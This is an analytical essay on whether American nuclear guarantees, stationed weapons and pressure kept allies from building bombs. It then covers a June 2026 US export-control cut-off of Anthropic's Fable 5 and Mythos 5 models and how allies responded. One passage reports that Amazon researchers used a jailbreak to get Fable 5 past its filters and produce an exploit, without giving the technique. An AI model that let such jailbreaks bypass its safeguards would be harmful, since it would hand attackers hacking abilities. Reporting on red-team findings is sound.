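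An enemy's view of this dependence also matters. British governments have argued since the 1960s that their force is a second centre of decision, meaning that Moscow has to reckon with a government in London that might fire even if Washington held back. The defence ministry wrote in 1980 that a force which plainly relied on American assent would not serve this purpose. According to Hoell, some Russian strategists have dismissed the British force as subordinate to the United States, while others have more recently concluded that they may have underestimated it. France has less need to persuade anyone that its force is independent. *The Europeanization of Deterrence* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) describes how President Emmanuel Macron announced an increase in French nuclear capabilities in March 2026 and outlined a European deterrent anchored by French forces.

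American opinion of independent nuclear forces changed too. In 1962 McNamara told NATO ministers that weak independent forces were expensive, soon obsolete and "lacking in credibility as a deterrent". In 1974 the United States joined its allies in declaring that the British and French forces strengthened the alliance's deterrence. By then the United States could no longer prevent Britain or France from having a nuclear force, and both forces were aimed at the Soviet Union.

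### The limits of comparing two countries

The two cases are good evidence that refusing help will not stop an ally with the scientists, industry and determination to build a bomb, but weaker evidence about what help achieves. Washington favoured Britain partly because Britain already agreed with it. "We have to have somebody to talk to in the world," Dean Rusk remarked in late 1962, ruling out de Gaulle. Britain's closeness to the United States may therefore have been as much a cause of the help as a result of it. De Gaulle also had reasons to leave NATO's command that missiles would not have removed, including his objection to placing French forces under foreign command.

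The United States refused to help both Britain and France at some times and helped them at others, so it would be more accurate to compare periods than countries. Britain built its first bomb during twelve years of refusal, and France received help from the early 1970s. Both countries built the bomb before they received substantial American help with weapons.

Britain and France were also unusual. Betts thinks they built nuclear forces mainly because they still saw themselves as great powers, regardless of American policy. A government with less money or ambition might have given up when Washington refused, or might never have started if Washington had offered enough. West Germany, which had the industry to build a bomb but never did, is a better test of whether American policy could sway such a government.

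## Did nuclear sharing keep allies from building their own weapons?

West Germany could have built a nuclear weapon but didn't. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey, which all hosted American nuclear weapons, didn't build their own either. According to van Hooft, American guarantees, "including nuclear sharing", were crucial in dissuading allies from starting their own programmes during the Cold War. This explanation combines causes that could each have worked or failed without the others.

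Three things may have kept allies from building their own nuclear weapons: the American guarantee to defend them, the stationing of American nuclear weapons on their territory, and pressure, meaning threats to punish an ally that started a weapons programme, above all by ending the guarantee. A country could have the guarantee without stationing, or stationing without the guarantee. Norway has had the guarantee since 1949 but does not allow nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime, while Morocco hosted American nuclear weapons in the early 1960s without an alliance treaty. If the guarantee alone restrained allies, the bombs stored in Europe were not needed for this purpose. If the threats restrained them, a gentler American policy might have led to more nuclear states.

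### Guarantees in the statistics

For a long time, officials had little to guide them on this question except what Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, call "precedent, anecdote, and intuition". Political scientists have since tried to answer it with statistics. They usually treat each country in each year as one observation and record whether the country was exploring, was actively pursuing or had acquired nuclear weapons. Then they estimate whether a guarantee made these steps less likely among otherwise similar countries. The countries need to be similar in the conditions that earlier research had shown made states more likely to get the bomb, which were enough industry, an intense rivalry and access to nuclear help from a more advanced state.

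The main study of guarantees is Bleek and Lorber (2013), *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*. Some earlier studies had found that a defence pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to seek the bomb, while others had found no effect. Bleek and Lorber improved the data on guarantees and re-examined the earlier work to see why the results conflicted. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce the inclination to proliferate, and according to Gartzke and Kroenig this held for exploring, pursuing and acquiring weapons alike. "Significantly" here means that chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, but the effect could still be small.

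*Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter 2014) distinguishes three things a protector can offer an ally: an alliance, nuclear weapons stationed on the ally's soil, and troops stationed there. It found strong evidence that stationed nuclear weapons reduce the ally's motive to build a bomb, very limited evidence that alliances do, and none that troops do. Bleek and Lorber's finding that the promise of protection itself works would suggest nearly the opposite.

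Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. An alliance can be anything from a vague treaty of friendship to a promise of nuclear retaliation, so studies of alliances and studies of nuclear guarantees may measure different things. Most hosts of American nuclear weapons also had American troops and an American promise of protection, so researchers can separate the effects only by relying on exceptions such as Norway and Morocco. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, including Britain and France, which did so as members of NATO, so reclassifying one or two countries can change a study's result.

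Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that only very powerful states, and weak states without "ironclad" guarantees, have decided that the bomb was essential to their security. Britain and France fit the first group reasonably well. But when a protected state starts a weapons programme, one can always say afterwards that its guarantee was not ironclad, and then no case could count against the rule. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) describes how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each went some way towards nuclear weapons during the Cold War despite having an American guarantee. The rule would be more useful if it gave a way to tell beforehand which guarantees were strong enough.

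### Whether stationed weapons deter an attack

The usual argument for stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil is that they make an attack less likely, which makes the ally feel safe and removes its reason for building its own. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, tested whether such deployments deter attacks. They used declassified documents and other historical sources to list every publicly known foreign deployment of nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and found 23 by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. They then compared how often host countries and other countries were attacked.

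*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014), which covers 1950 to 2000, found that having a nuclear-armed ally made an attack less likely, and that such alliances deterred much better than ordinary ones. Hosting the ally's weapons made no detectable further difference. The paper treats alliances and stationed weapons as two ways for a government to show that it is serious. An alliance ties the government's hands with a public promise that would be embarrassing and damaging to break, while stationing weapons abroad sinks costs, since the government spends money in advance on something like a foreign nuclear base.

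A real difference could have gone undetected. Attacks on allies of nuclear powers are rare, so even a useful safeguard might not show up in the figures. Governments may also have put the weapons where attack was most likely, which would hide some of their benefit. Still, the result counts against the view that a promise to defend an ally is empty unless there are bombs in that ally's country.

It also contradicts Reiter less than it seems to, because reassuring an ally takes more than deterring its enemy. Weapons that do nothing more to deter the enemy could still reassure the host, which can see the vaults and train its pilots for the mission. But how much they reassured hosts is also uncertain. Betts thinks the alliance came closest to really sharing control around 1960, when German pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. President Eisenhower wanted American custody to amount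 to "titular possession only". Betts sees no sign that this eased European strategists' doubts about the American promise. That may be because hardly anyone outside the professional military knew about it.

### Why some allies got the weapons and others didn't

Allies were not chosen at random to host nuclear weapons, so a simple comparison of hosts with other allies can mislead badly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an alliance has equal numbers of exposed and sheltered members. Without weapons on their territory, 50 per cent of the exposed members and 10 per cent of the sheltered ones would start a nuclear programme. The patron stations weapons in half of the member countries. In one case, four-fifths of the hosts are exposed, and the weapons halve every host's chance of starting a programme. In the other, four-fifths of the hosts are sheltered, and the weapons have no effect.

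| What is really true | Hosts that start a programme | Other allies that start one |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons halve the risk, and most go to exposed allies | 21% | 18% |
| The weapons do nothing, and most go to sheltered allies | 18% | 42% |

In the first version, useful weapons look slightly harmful, while in the second, useless weapons seem to cut the risk by more than half. Researchers can correct for things they can measure, such as an ally's enemies and industry, but they can't correct well for a leader's private wish for a bomb.

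So it matters why nuclear powers stationed weapons where they did. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2013), also by Fuhrmann and Sechser, found that they did so mainly to protect allies and to project their own military power. Gartzke and Kroenig summarise the evidence as inconsistent with the idea that nuclear powers placed weapons abroad to stop the hosts from building their own, though the weapons could have had that effect unintentionally. If most of the weapons went to the allies in greatest danger, the actual deployments resemble the first row of the table, and Reiter may even have underestimated the effect of stationing.

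But allies also choose whether to host. Reiter points out that a threatened state may refuse foreign nuclear weapons because it fears they will drag it into another country's war. De Gaulle refused to let the United States keep nuclear weapons in France outside French control, and in 1959 the Americans moved their nuclear-capable aircraft to other countries. The ally most determined to have its own bomb was therefore not among the hosts, which makes hosting look better at preventing bombs than it was. This shifts the error toward the second row. It isn't clear which bias is larger, and with so few allies in the data, a single country like France can greatly affect the result.

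Comparisons across countries can also mislead because Washington sometimes strengthened a guarantee in response to an ally's interest in the bomb. In a table of country-years, that ally has both a strong guarantee and a weapons programme, as if the guarantee had failed. Following one country through time avoids some of these problems, and among American allies it is most instructive for West Germany and South Korea.

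### West Germany, 1954 to 1969

In 1954 West Germany promised its allies that it would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory. The promise did not cover making them elsewhere, and in 1957 and 1958 its government explored joint nuclear work with France and Italy, until de Gaulle ended it. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969. In between, it had acquired everything nuclear sharing could offer: American bombs, crews who trained with them and, from 1967, a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group.

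In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy draws on the years from 1954 to 1969 to argue that a powerful patron may have to threaten to abandon a weaker ally militarily, as well as guarantee its security, to keep it from building the bomb. The standard theory holds that the guarantee alone can be enough. West Germany had Soviet divisions on its border and no nuclear weapons of its own, so abandonment was about the most serious threat Washington could make.

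Betts describes a less stubborn West Germany that did not press for an independent force and encouraged the "softer alternative" of sharing, which worried the other allies less. He thinks sharing was part of the reason no NATO allies besides Britain and France built nuclear weapons. West German interest in nuclear weapons worried Moscow and was one of the causes of the Berlin crisis that began in 1958.

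Both accounts can be partly right, because officials within a government disagree and West Germany had several chancellors in those years. But Gerzhoy's argument is more useful for separating the causes. American weapons and the American promise were in place for most of the period, yet West German interest in the bomb persisted, so something else must have helped to end it. Gerzhoy doesn't show that threats alone would have worked. A West German government with no bombs on its soil, no voice in planning and only threats from Washington might well have decided it had little to lose.

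### South Korea in the 1970s

South Korea's protection changed noticeably within a few years, which makes its government's reaction easier to trace. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's partners would have to do more to defend themselves. In 1971 he withdrew one of the two American army divisions in South Korea. According to Betts, President Park Chung-hee secretly ordered a fifteen-year plan for nuclear power that same year, and weapons research followed.

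The Ford administration stopped the research a few years later by applying pressure and, as a reward, dropping a plan to abolish a joint American and South Korean military organisation. The next president, Jimmy Carter, announced that he would withdraw the remaining division as well. He reversed that decision after an argument in Washington and a new intelligence assessment of North Korea's strength. Betts concludes that South Korea gave up the weapons effort when Washington both insisted on it and reaffirmed its own commitment.

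The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea from 1958 to 1991, so they were there both when Park's programme began and when it ended. Their constant presence can't explain why the government changed its mind twice. Taiwan hosted American nuclear weapons until 1974, and it also pursued a bomb. These two cases suggest that stationing weapons in an allied country isn't enough to keep it from trying to build its own, though it may lower the odds.

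Bleek and Lorber paired their statistics with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. The timing supports them, because South Korea started its weapons programme when the American promise looked weaker. The case also adds to Reiter's finding that stationed troops have no effect on proliferation. The number of American soldiers in a country may well be a poor predictor of whether it will want a bomb, but a sudden cut can matter, because the host can take it as a sign that the rest will leave too. A study that compares troop levels across countries could easily miss this.

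South Korea can't settle how much was pressure and how much was reassurance, because the Ford administration used both at once.

### How the threat depends on the promise

Blankenship (2018) argues in *Promises under Pressure* that a patron gives up bargaining leverage when it reassures an ally, because an ally that feels certain of protection doesn't fear losing it. A threat to withdraw protection also fails if the ally expects none, so it works only when the ally believes the promise but thinks it has conditions.

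A little arithmetic makes the point. Let *p* be the chance, in the ally's eyes, that the patron would really defend it, *q* the chance that the patron would walk away if the ally built a bomb, and *G* the value of being defended. By building a bomb, the ally can expect to lose protection worth

*p* × *q* × *G*.

Suppose the patron's protection is worth 100 to an ally (*G*), the ally is 80 per cent confident of receiving it (*p*), and it sees a 50 per cent chance that the patron would leave if it built a bomb (*q*). By building one, the ally would give up an expected 40, which may be enough to stop it. If its confidence in the patron falls to 20 per cent, it would give up only 10, and its own bomb would be more valuable because it expects less help. If its confidence stays at 80 per cent but it sees only a 10 per cent chance that the patron would leave, it would give up 8. A patron can therefore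 lose influence over an ally's nuclear plans if the ally doubts either that the patron would protect it or that the patron would leave if it built a bomb.

### When nuclear help spreads the bomb

Protection affects whether an ally wants nuclear weapons, while technical help affects whether it can make them. Several studies find that such help raises the risk of proliferation. Gartzke and Kroenig summarise this work, including Kroenig's own argument that transfers of sensitive nuclear technology can make proliferation more likely. Fuhrmann argues the same about agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation. Brown and Kaplow studied technical projects run by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also inspects civil nuclear sites. They found that countries receiving certain kinds of project, particularly on the fuel cycle, were at greater risk of acquiring nuclear weapons.

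A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and a plant that reprocesses spent fuel separates plutonium. Civil programmes also train engineers, so a later government that wants a weapon starts from a much better position. A country can acquire this latent capacity without intending to build a weapon.

Selection is a problem here as well. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with enrichment, so part of the link may exist because the ambition led to the request for help. Brown and Kaplow found the danger mainly in fuel-cycle projects, but this doesn't show whether the help led to the ambition or followed from it, since a government seeking a bomb would ask for those projects.

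Nuclear sharing in NATO gave the host countries almost no technical help of this sort, and Britain received American designs only once it had its own bomb. The findings about technical help therefore suggest a risk in giving a nervous ally technology instead of stationing weapons there. They are not evidence that stationing weapons in Germany or Italy brought those countries closer to building their own.

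That is a current issue with South Korea, which agreed with the United States in October 2025 to cooperate on nuclear-powered submarines, whose reactors need enriched uranium. In *Friendly Proliferation*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Chevreuil (2026) asked 42 American experts what they thought of the deal. Fourteen saw it mainly as a way to manage the alliance, a "pressure-release valve" for South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons. Nine thought it risked bringing South Korea closer to having them. Eleven saw it mainly as a business deal, given the $150 billion of investment planned for American shipyards, and five doubted that it was technically feasible.

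### The debate over letting allies build

Chevreuil mainly discusses "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington could let some allies get nuclear weapons, or even help them do so. Donald Trump suggested in 2016 that Japanese and South Korean bombs might be inevitable and even beneficial, though he also expressed concern about proliferation. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's head of policy, argued before taking office that the balance of power against China must sometimes come before nonproliferation. In office he has said that the United States would "strenuously oppose" proliferation, particularly in Europe.

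Between December 2025 and March 2026, Chevreuil interviewed people from 25 think tanks, universities and laboratories, asking each the same 20 questions. Half of the interviewees had held official posts, and 30 specialised in nuclear policy. Nearly all said that their circles discussed friendly proliferation. Twenty-one described the general view in those circles as negative, 15 as mixed or becoming more favourable, and four as plainly positive. Experts who knew more about nuclear proliferation were less likely to favour the idea, while specialists in grand strategy or in a particular region were more curious about it. Thirty thought it unlikely to become official policy. Seven thought Washington might drift into "silent acquiescence", where it neither helps an ally's programme nor does much to stop it.

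Acquiescence would matter even if nobody announced it, because the ally would think it less likely that building a bomb would end American protection. Chevreuil's experts suggest that an ally might even bluff about going nuclear to get a firmer guarantee, and find that the administration approves. American law still imposes sanctions on states that test a nuclear device, including allies. But 35 of the 42 experts thought that the official system for vetting such decisions had weakened badly or disappeared.

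Confidence in the promise is falling as well. Van Hooft notes that the American defence strategy of 2026 keeps the nuclear guarantee to Europe but expects the allies to take the main responsibility for conventional defence. Chevreuil reports that 41 of her experts thought allies were already hedging against abandonment and regional threats or soon would be, although her breakdown of that figure adds up to only 39 (eight for "already" and 31 for "soon").

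These were American experts, most of them in Washington, and Chevreuil does not present them as a representative sample. Their views are better evidence of opinion in Washington than of what South Korea or Poland will do. Betts cites surveys in which up to 76 per cent of the South Korean public wanted the country to have its own nuclear weapons. Two-thirds of the elite were against it or unsure, but half of that group said they would change their minds if the United States abandoned South Korea, which would raise elite support from about a third to about two-thirds.

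An ally has practical reasons to hesitate before building its own weapons. Some of Chevreuil's experts think it would need at least a decade to build a force and strong American protection throughout. The United States would have a reason not to provide that protection, because it would lose influence over the ally once the force was ready. Chevreuil recommends that Washington state openly that its guarantees depend on allies staying non-nuclear. This would restore that condition to the guarantees, but it would have little effect on an ally that no longer believes them.

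### How much each cause contributed

The guarantee probably did the most to keep allies from building their own weapons. Bleek and Lorber's statistics support this, and South Korea began to look for alternatives just when the guarantee seemed to weaken. Reiter's result for alliances was weak, however, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A guarantee was clearly not enough by itself, as Britain, France and Taiwan showed, but it is hard to find an ally that pressure alone kept from the bomb.

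American pressure was very likely important in West Germany and South Korea, and perhaps decisive in South Korea, where a programme was already under way. It is almost impossible to know how much it mattered elsewhere. When a threat works perfectly, the ally never starts a programme and Washington never has to say anything, so there is no evidence to find. Scholars also write about the cases where threats were visible, so the published record may exaggerate how often Washington needed them.

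The case that stationing weapons kept allies from building their own is the weakest of the three, though not negligible. Reiter found strong evidence for it, and stationing gave allied governments something to show their voters and a reason to sit in on nuclear planning. But South Korea and Taiwan both pursued weapons programmes while American nuclear weapons were in their countries. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from Canada in 1984, South Korea in 1991 and Greece in 2001, and none of the three has built a bomb. However, all of them kept the American guarantee, and the South Korean and Greek withdrawals came when the Cold War was ending or already over, so these cases are a fairly weak test of whether stationing mattered.

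## The American cut-off of two AI models in June 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups and set terms for each on buying advanced American chips and obtaining the weights of leading models. Close allies got the easiest terms, most other countries faced limits on how many chips they could buy, and rivals such as China and Russia were largely shut out. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Under the rule, each government at least knew which group it belonged to, whereas in June 2026 Washington cut off foreigners' access to two American models through a private letter to one company.

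### Project Glasswing

The company was Anthropic, of San Francisco. On 7 April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), it gave a group of technology and security firms a preview of Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Attackers as well as defenders can use this skill, so Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access only to organisations that would use the model for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. All of them had hosted access, through Anthropic or one of three large American cloud companies, and none received the weights.

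Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, recalls that foreign diplomats were frustrated that the programme at first accepted only American participants. Britain was one of the few countries that could evaluate the model early on, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The first partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic did not name the new organisations, but the Financial Times named some of them, according to a summary by Capital Brief. They included NATO, the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and partners in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and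 other friendly countries. ENISA would be the first EU body to use the model, and the European Commission had learned of this only the weekend before, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Each new organisation still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so many of the allies invited could not yet use the model on 2 June.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was released to everyone and used the same underlying model, with filters meant to block its hacking abilities. If someone could get past the filters, the public would have something close to Mythos 5.

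### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

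Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. It left its older models running. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A payment card or an internet address may show where a customer is, but not whether the person typing is a citizen. Anthropic could have breached the order by serving an American bank with one Indian engineer on its security team.

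This clumsiness probably helped the allies, because American companies and agencies also lost the models and had every reason to press for their return. It may not help them again. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can sort its users by nationality next time, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access, and there would be less pressure to reverse the decision.

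### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used that power before. The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. These letters take effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and Commerce has used them fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

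The stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The regulation that Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence users only from a defined list of countries. His order covered everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, so it applied to French naval officers as well as Russian spies. The Harvard Law Review essay calls the choice of regulation odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

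A more basic question is whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Someone who receives a model's weights has clearly received the technology, but a Fable user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back without seeing the weights. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

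Commerce could reply that distillation makes access a slow form of release. Harvard Law Review argues that the chance of distillation shouldn't make access a release, because the chance of reverse engineering doesn't have that effect for ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports leave out the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work out the human-readable source code from it.

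Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal basis at least plausible on its face. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes a model's answer if it helps someone build a cyberweapon. This would justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

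The critics have the stronger legal argument, but winning it would have helped the allies little in June. Anthropic complied with the controls and negotiated. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. An eventual ruling for Legion could restrain the next Commerce Secretary, but courts rarely move fast enough to help an ally that needs a model within days.

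### Why the government acted, and what its critics replied

The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had used one to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

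Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as making a cyberweapon operable, and that officials asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", so the government reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort.

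Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It then ran the same tests on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Kimi is Chinese, so if Anthropic's results are right, the Chinese intelligence officers mentioned in Lutnick's letter could have done everything in the Amazon report with a model from their own country.

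Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it. It doesn't address one of the government's worries, though. Only the filters kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities, and Anthropic had written that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of abilities. An official might reasonably treat a small hole in the filters as a warning of a larger one. But Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, so that a limited jailbreak could succeed without reaching anything dangerous. Its staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the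 government had approved the release.

The worry about filters also can't explain why Lutnick barred foreigners from Mythos 5, whose users were vetted partners with few filters to bypass. Officials seem to have had a separate concern. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider. That might have justified removing one partner, but hardly cutting off every hospital, power company and allied government agency in the programme.

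Some critics suspected that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove a grudge, since officials could be pleased to see Anthropic embarrassed and still be right about the risk, but it made the security case harder for allies to accept.

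Security professionals mostly sided with the company. On Sunday 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* counts more than 100 American and allied signatories within a week, so more people presumably signed later. Many called the decision self-defeating and said it had weakened collective cyber defence.

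Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress were unhappy about the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether his department had consulted other agencies, as the 2018 Act requires before the department names an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered some of these questions at a hearing in July. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place, but maintained that such letters did not need one.

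For allies, the most important disclosure about the episode may be that nobody had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. These departments normally review applications for export licences, and their officials are the people in Washington most likely to ask how a decision will affect an alliance.

### "Trusted partners" at the G7

Leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, met at Evian in France three days after the cut-off. On the sidelines of the opening dinner, several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban, but no agreement followed. The partners could be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route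 to America's top AI models* reports that the allies argued better tools would help them build stronger defences against China and other rivals.

Whether Washington trusts countries or companies affects who controls access inside an allied state. If it trusted countries, an allied government could decide which of its own ministries, banks and hospitals got access, much as a host air force chooses its own pilots. If it trusted companies one by one, American officials would in effect license individual organisations inside allied states, and could drop any of them without a formal dispute with the government concerned.

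Washington soon used the phrase more narrowly. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. These were more than 100 American companies and agencies listed in an annex to his letter. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model too, so a French engineer at an American bank on the list regained access before the French government did. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

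### The return of the two models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned separately, and accounts of the dates vary because some use the day the US government gave its approval and others the day service resumed. The German Marshall Fund, for example, says Mythos 5 returned to approved users on 30 June, but Anthropic dates the government's approval to 26 June and wrote on 30 June that it had already restored those users' access.

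| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Washington approves more than 100 American organisations |
| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls | Washington lifts the controls; approved American organisations already have it back |
| 1 July | Back for users worldwide | Access restored, according to Anthropic, though talks on foreign partners had been continuing the day before |
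| 10 September | In general use | ENISA now testing it |

Anthropic changed little about the model itself to get the restrictions lifted. It trained a better filter, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests, which go to an older model instead. The company also agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on procedures for future models. In return, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement but kept the right to reimpose it "should circumstances change" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

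Allied governments had no part in this settlement. Anthropic promised American agencies early access to new models, threat reports before publication and a share of its computing power for testing. An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the US government before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not take part.

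European officials waited longest for Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes long negotiations. The cut-off may not have caused the whole delay, since ENISA had to meet security requirements anyway. But the agency had expected access in early June and spent the summer without a tool its American counterparts were using.

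### How the allies responded

Within two days of the cut-off, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told reporters, "It is never a good idea to have one option," according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call" for Europe. A White House spokesman replied that the government was balancing innovation against security concerns that also affected the allies.

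The European Commission had launched a Tech Sovereignty Package at the start of June. The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, to expand the computing infrastructure behind frontier AI, and an open-source strategy to develop European tools. The Commission also wants many more data centres and much more chip production. These plans predate the cut-off, which at most strengthened the political case for them. In July the Commission added an action plan on cybersecurity and AI that responds much more directly to the cut-off. It aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models and to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to them.

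RUSI reports that a group of companies in Britain, including the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK, announced that they would help design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". They know what a military customer needs, but they are not known for training large models, and an announcement by likely users is far from a working system. France's domestic intelligence agency also announced in June that it was replacing Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with the French firm ChapsVision, and Germany's made a similar change. Such contracts usually take many months to arrange, so these decisions probably reflect distrust that predates the cut-off.

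Kerry had seen that distrust grow before, in 2013, when he was acting US Secretary of Commerce and Edward Snowden leaked documents on American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which implied that it might apply to everyone else. Kerry remembers having to push the White House to consider the commercial damage in a discussion entirely about national security. He thinks the ban on foreign users repeated the mistake by treating allies as adversaries. He counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, though most of these must have begun before June.

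The German Marshall Fund wants the two sides to settle such disputes before they lead to a shutdown. It proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, attached to an existing commitment between Washington and Brussels to recognise each other's cybersecurity standards. It also points out that the allies have bargaining power, because Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry and American controls on AI will work badly without them. Existing export control groups are too slow because they decide by consensus among many members.

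This bargaining power is real but hard to use quickly. Withholding Dutch chip-making machines would hurt the United States over years, whereas Lutnick's letter took effect in 90 minutes. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, doubts that any other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration reconsider.

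### One key, and no duty to consult

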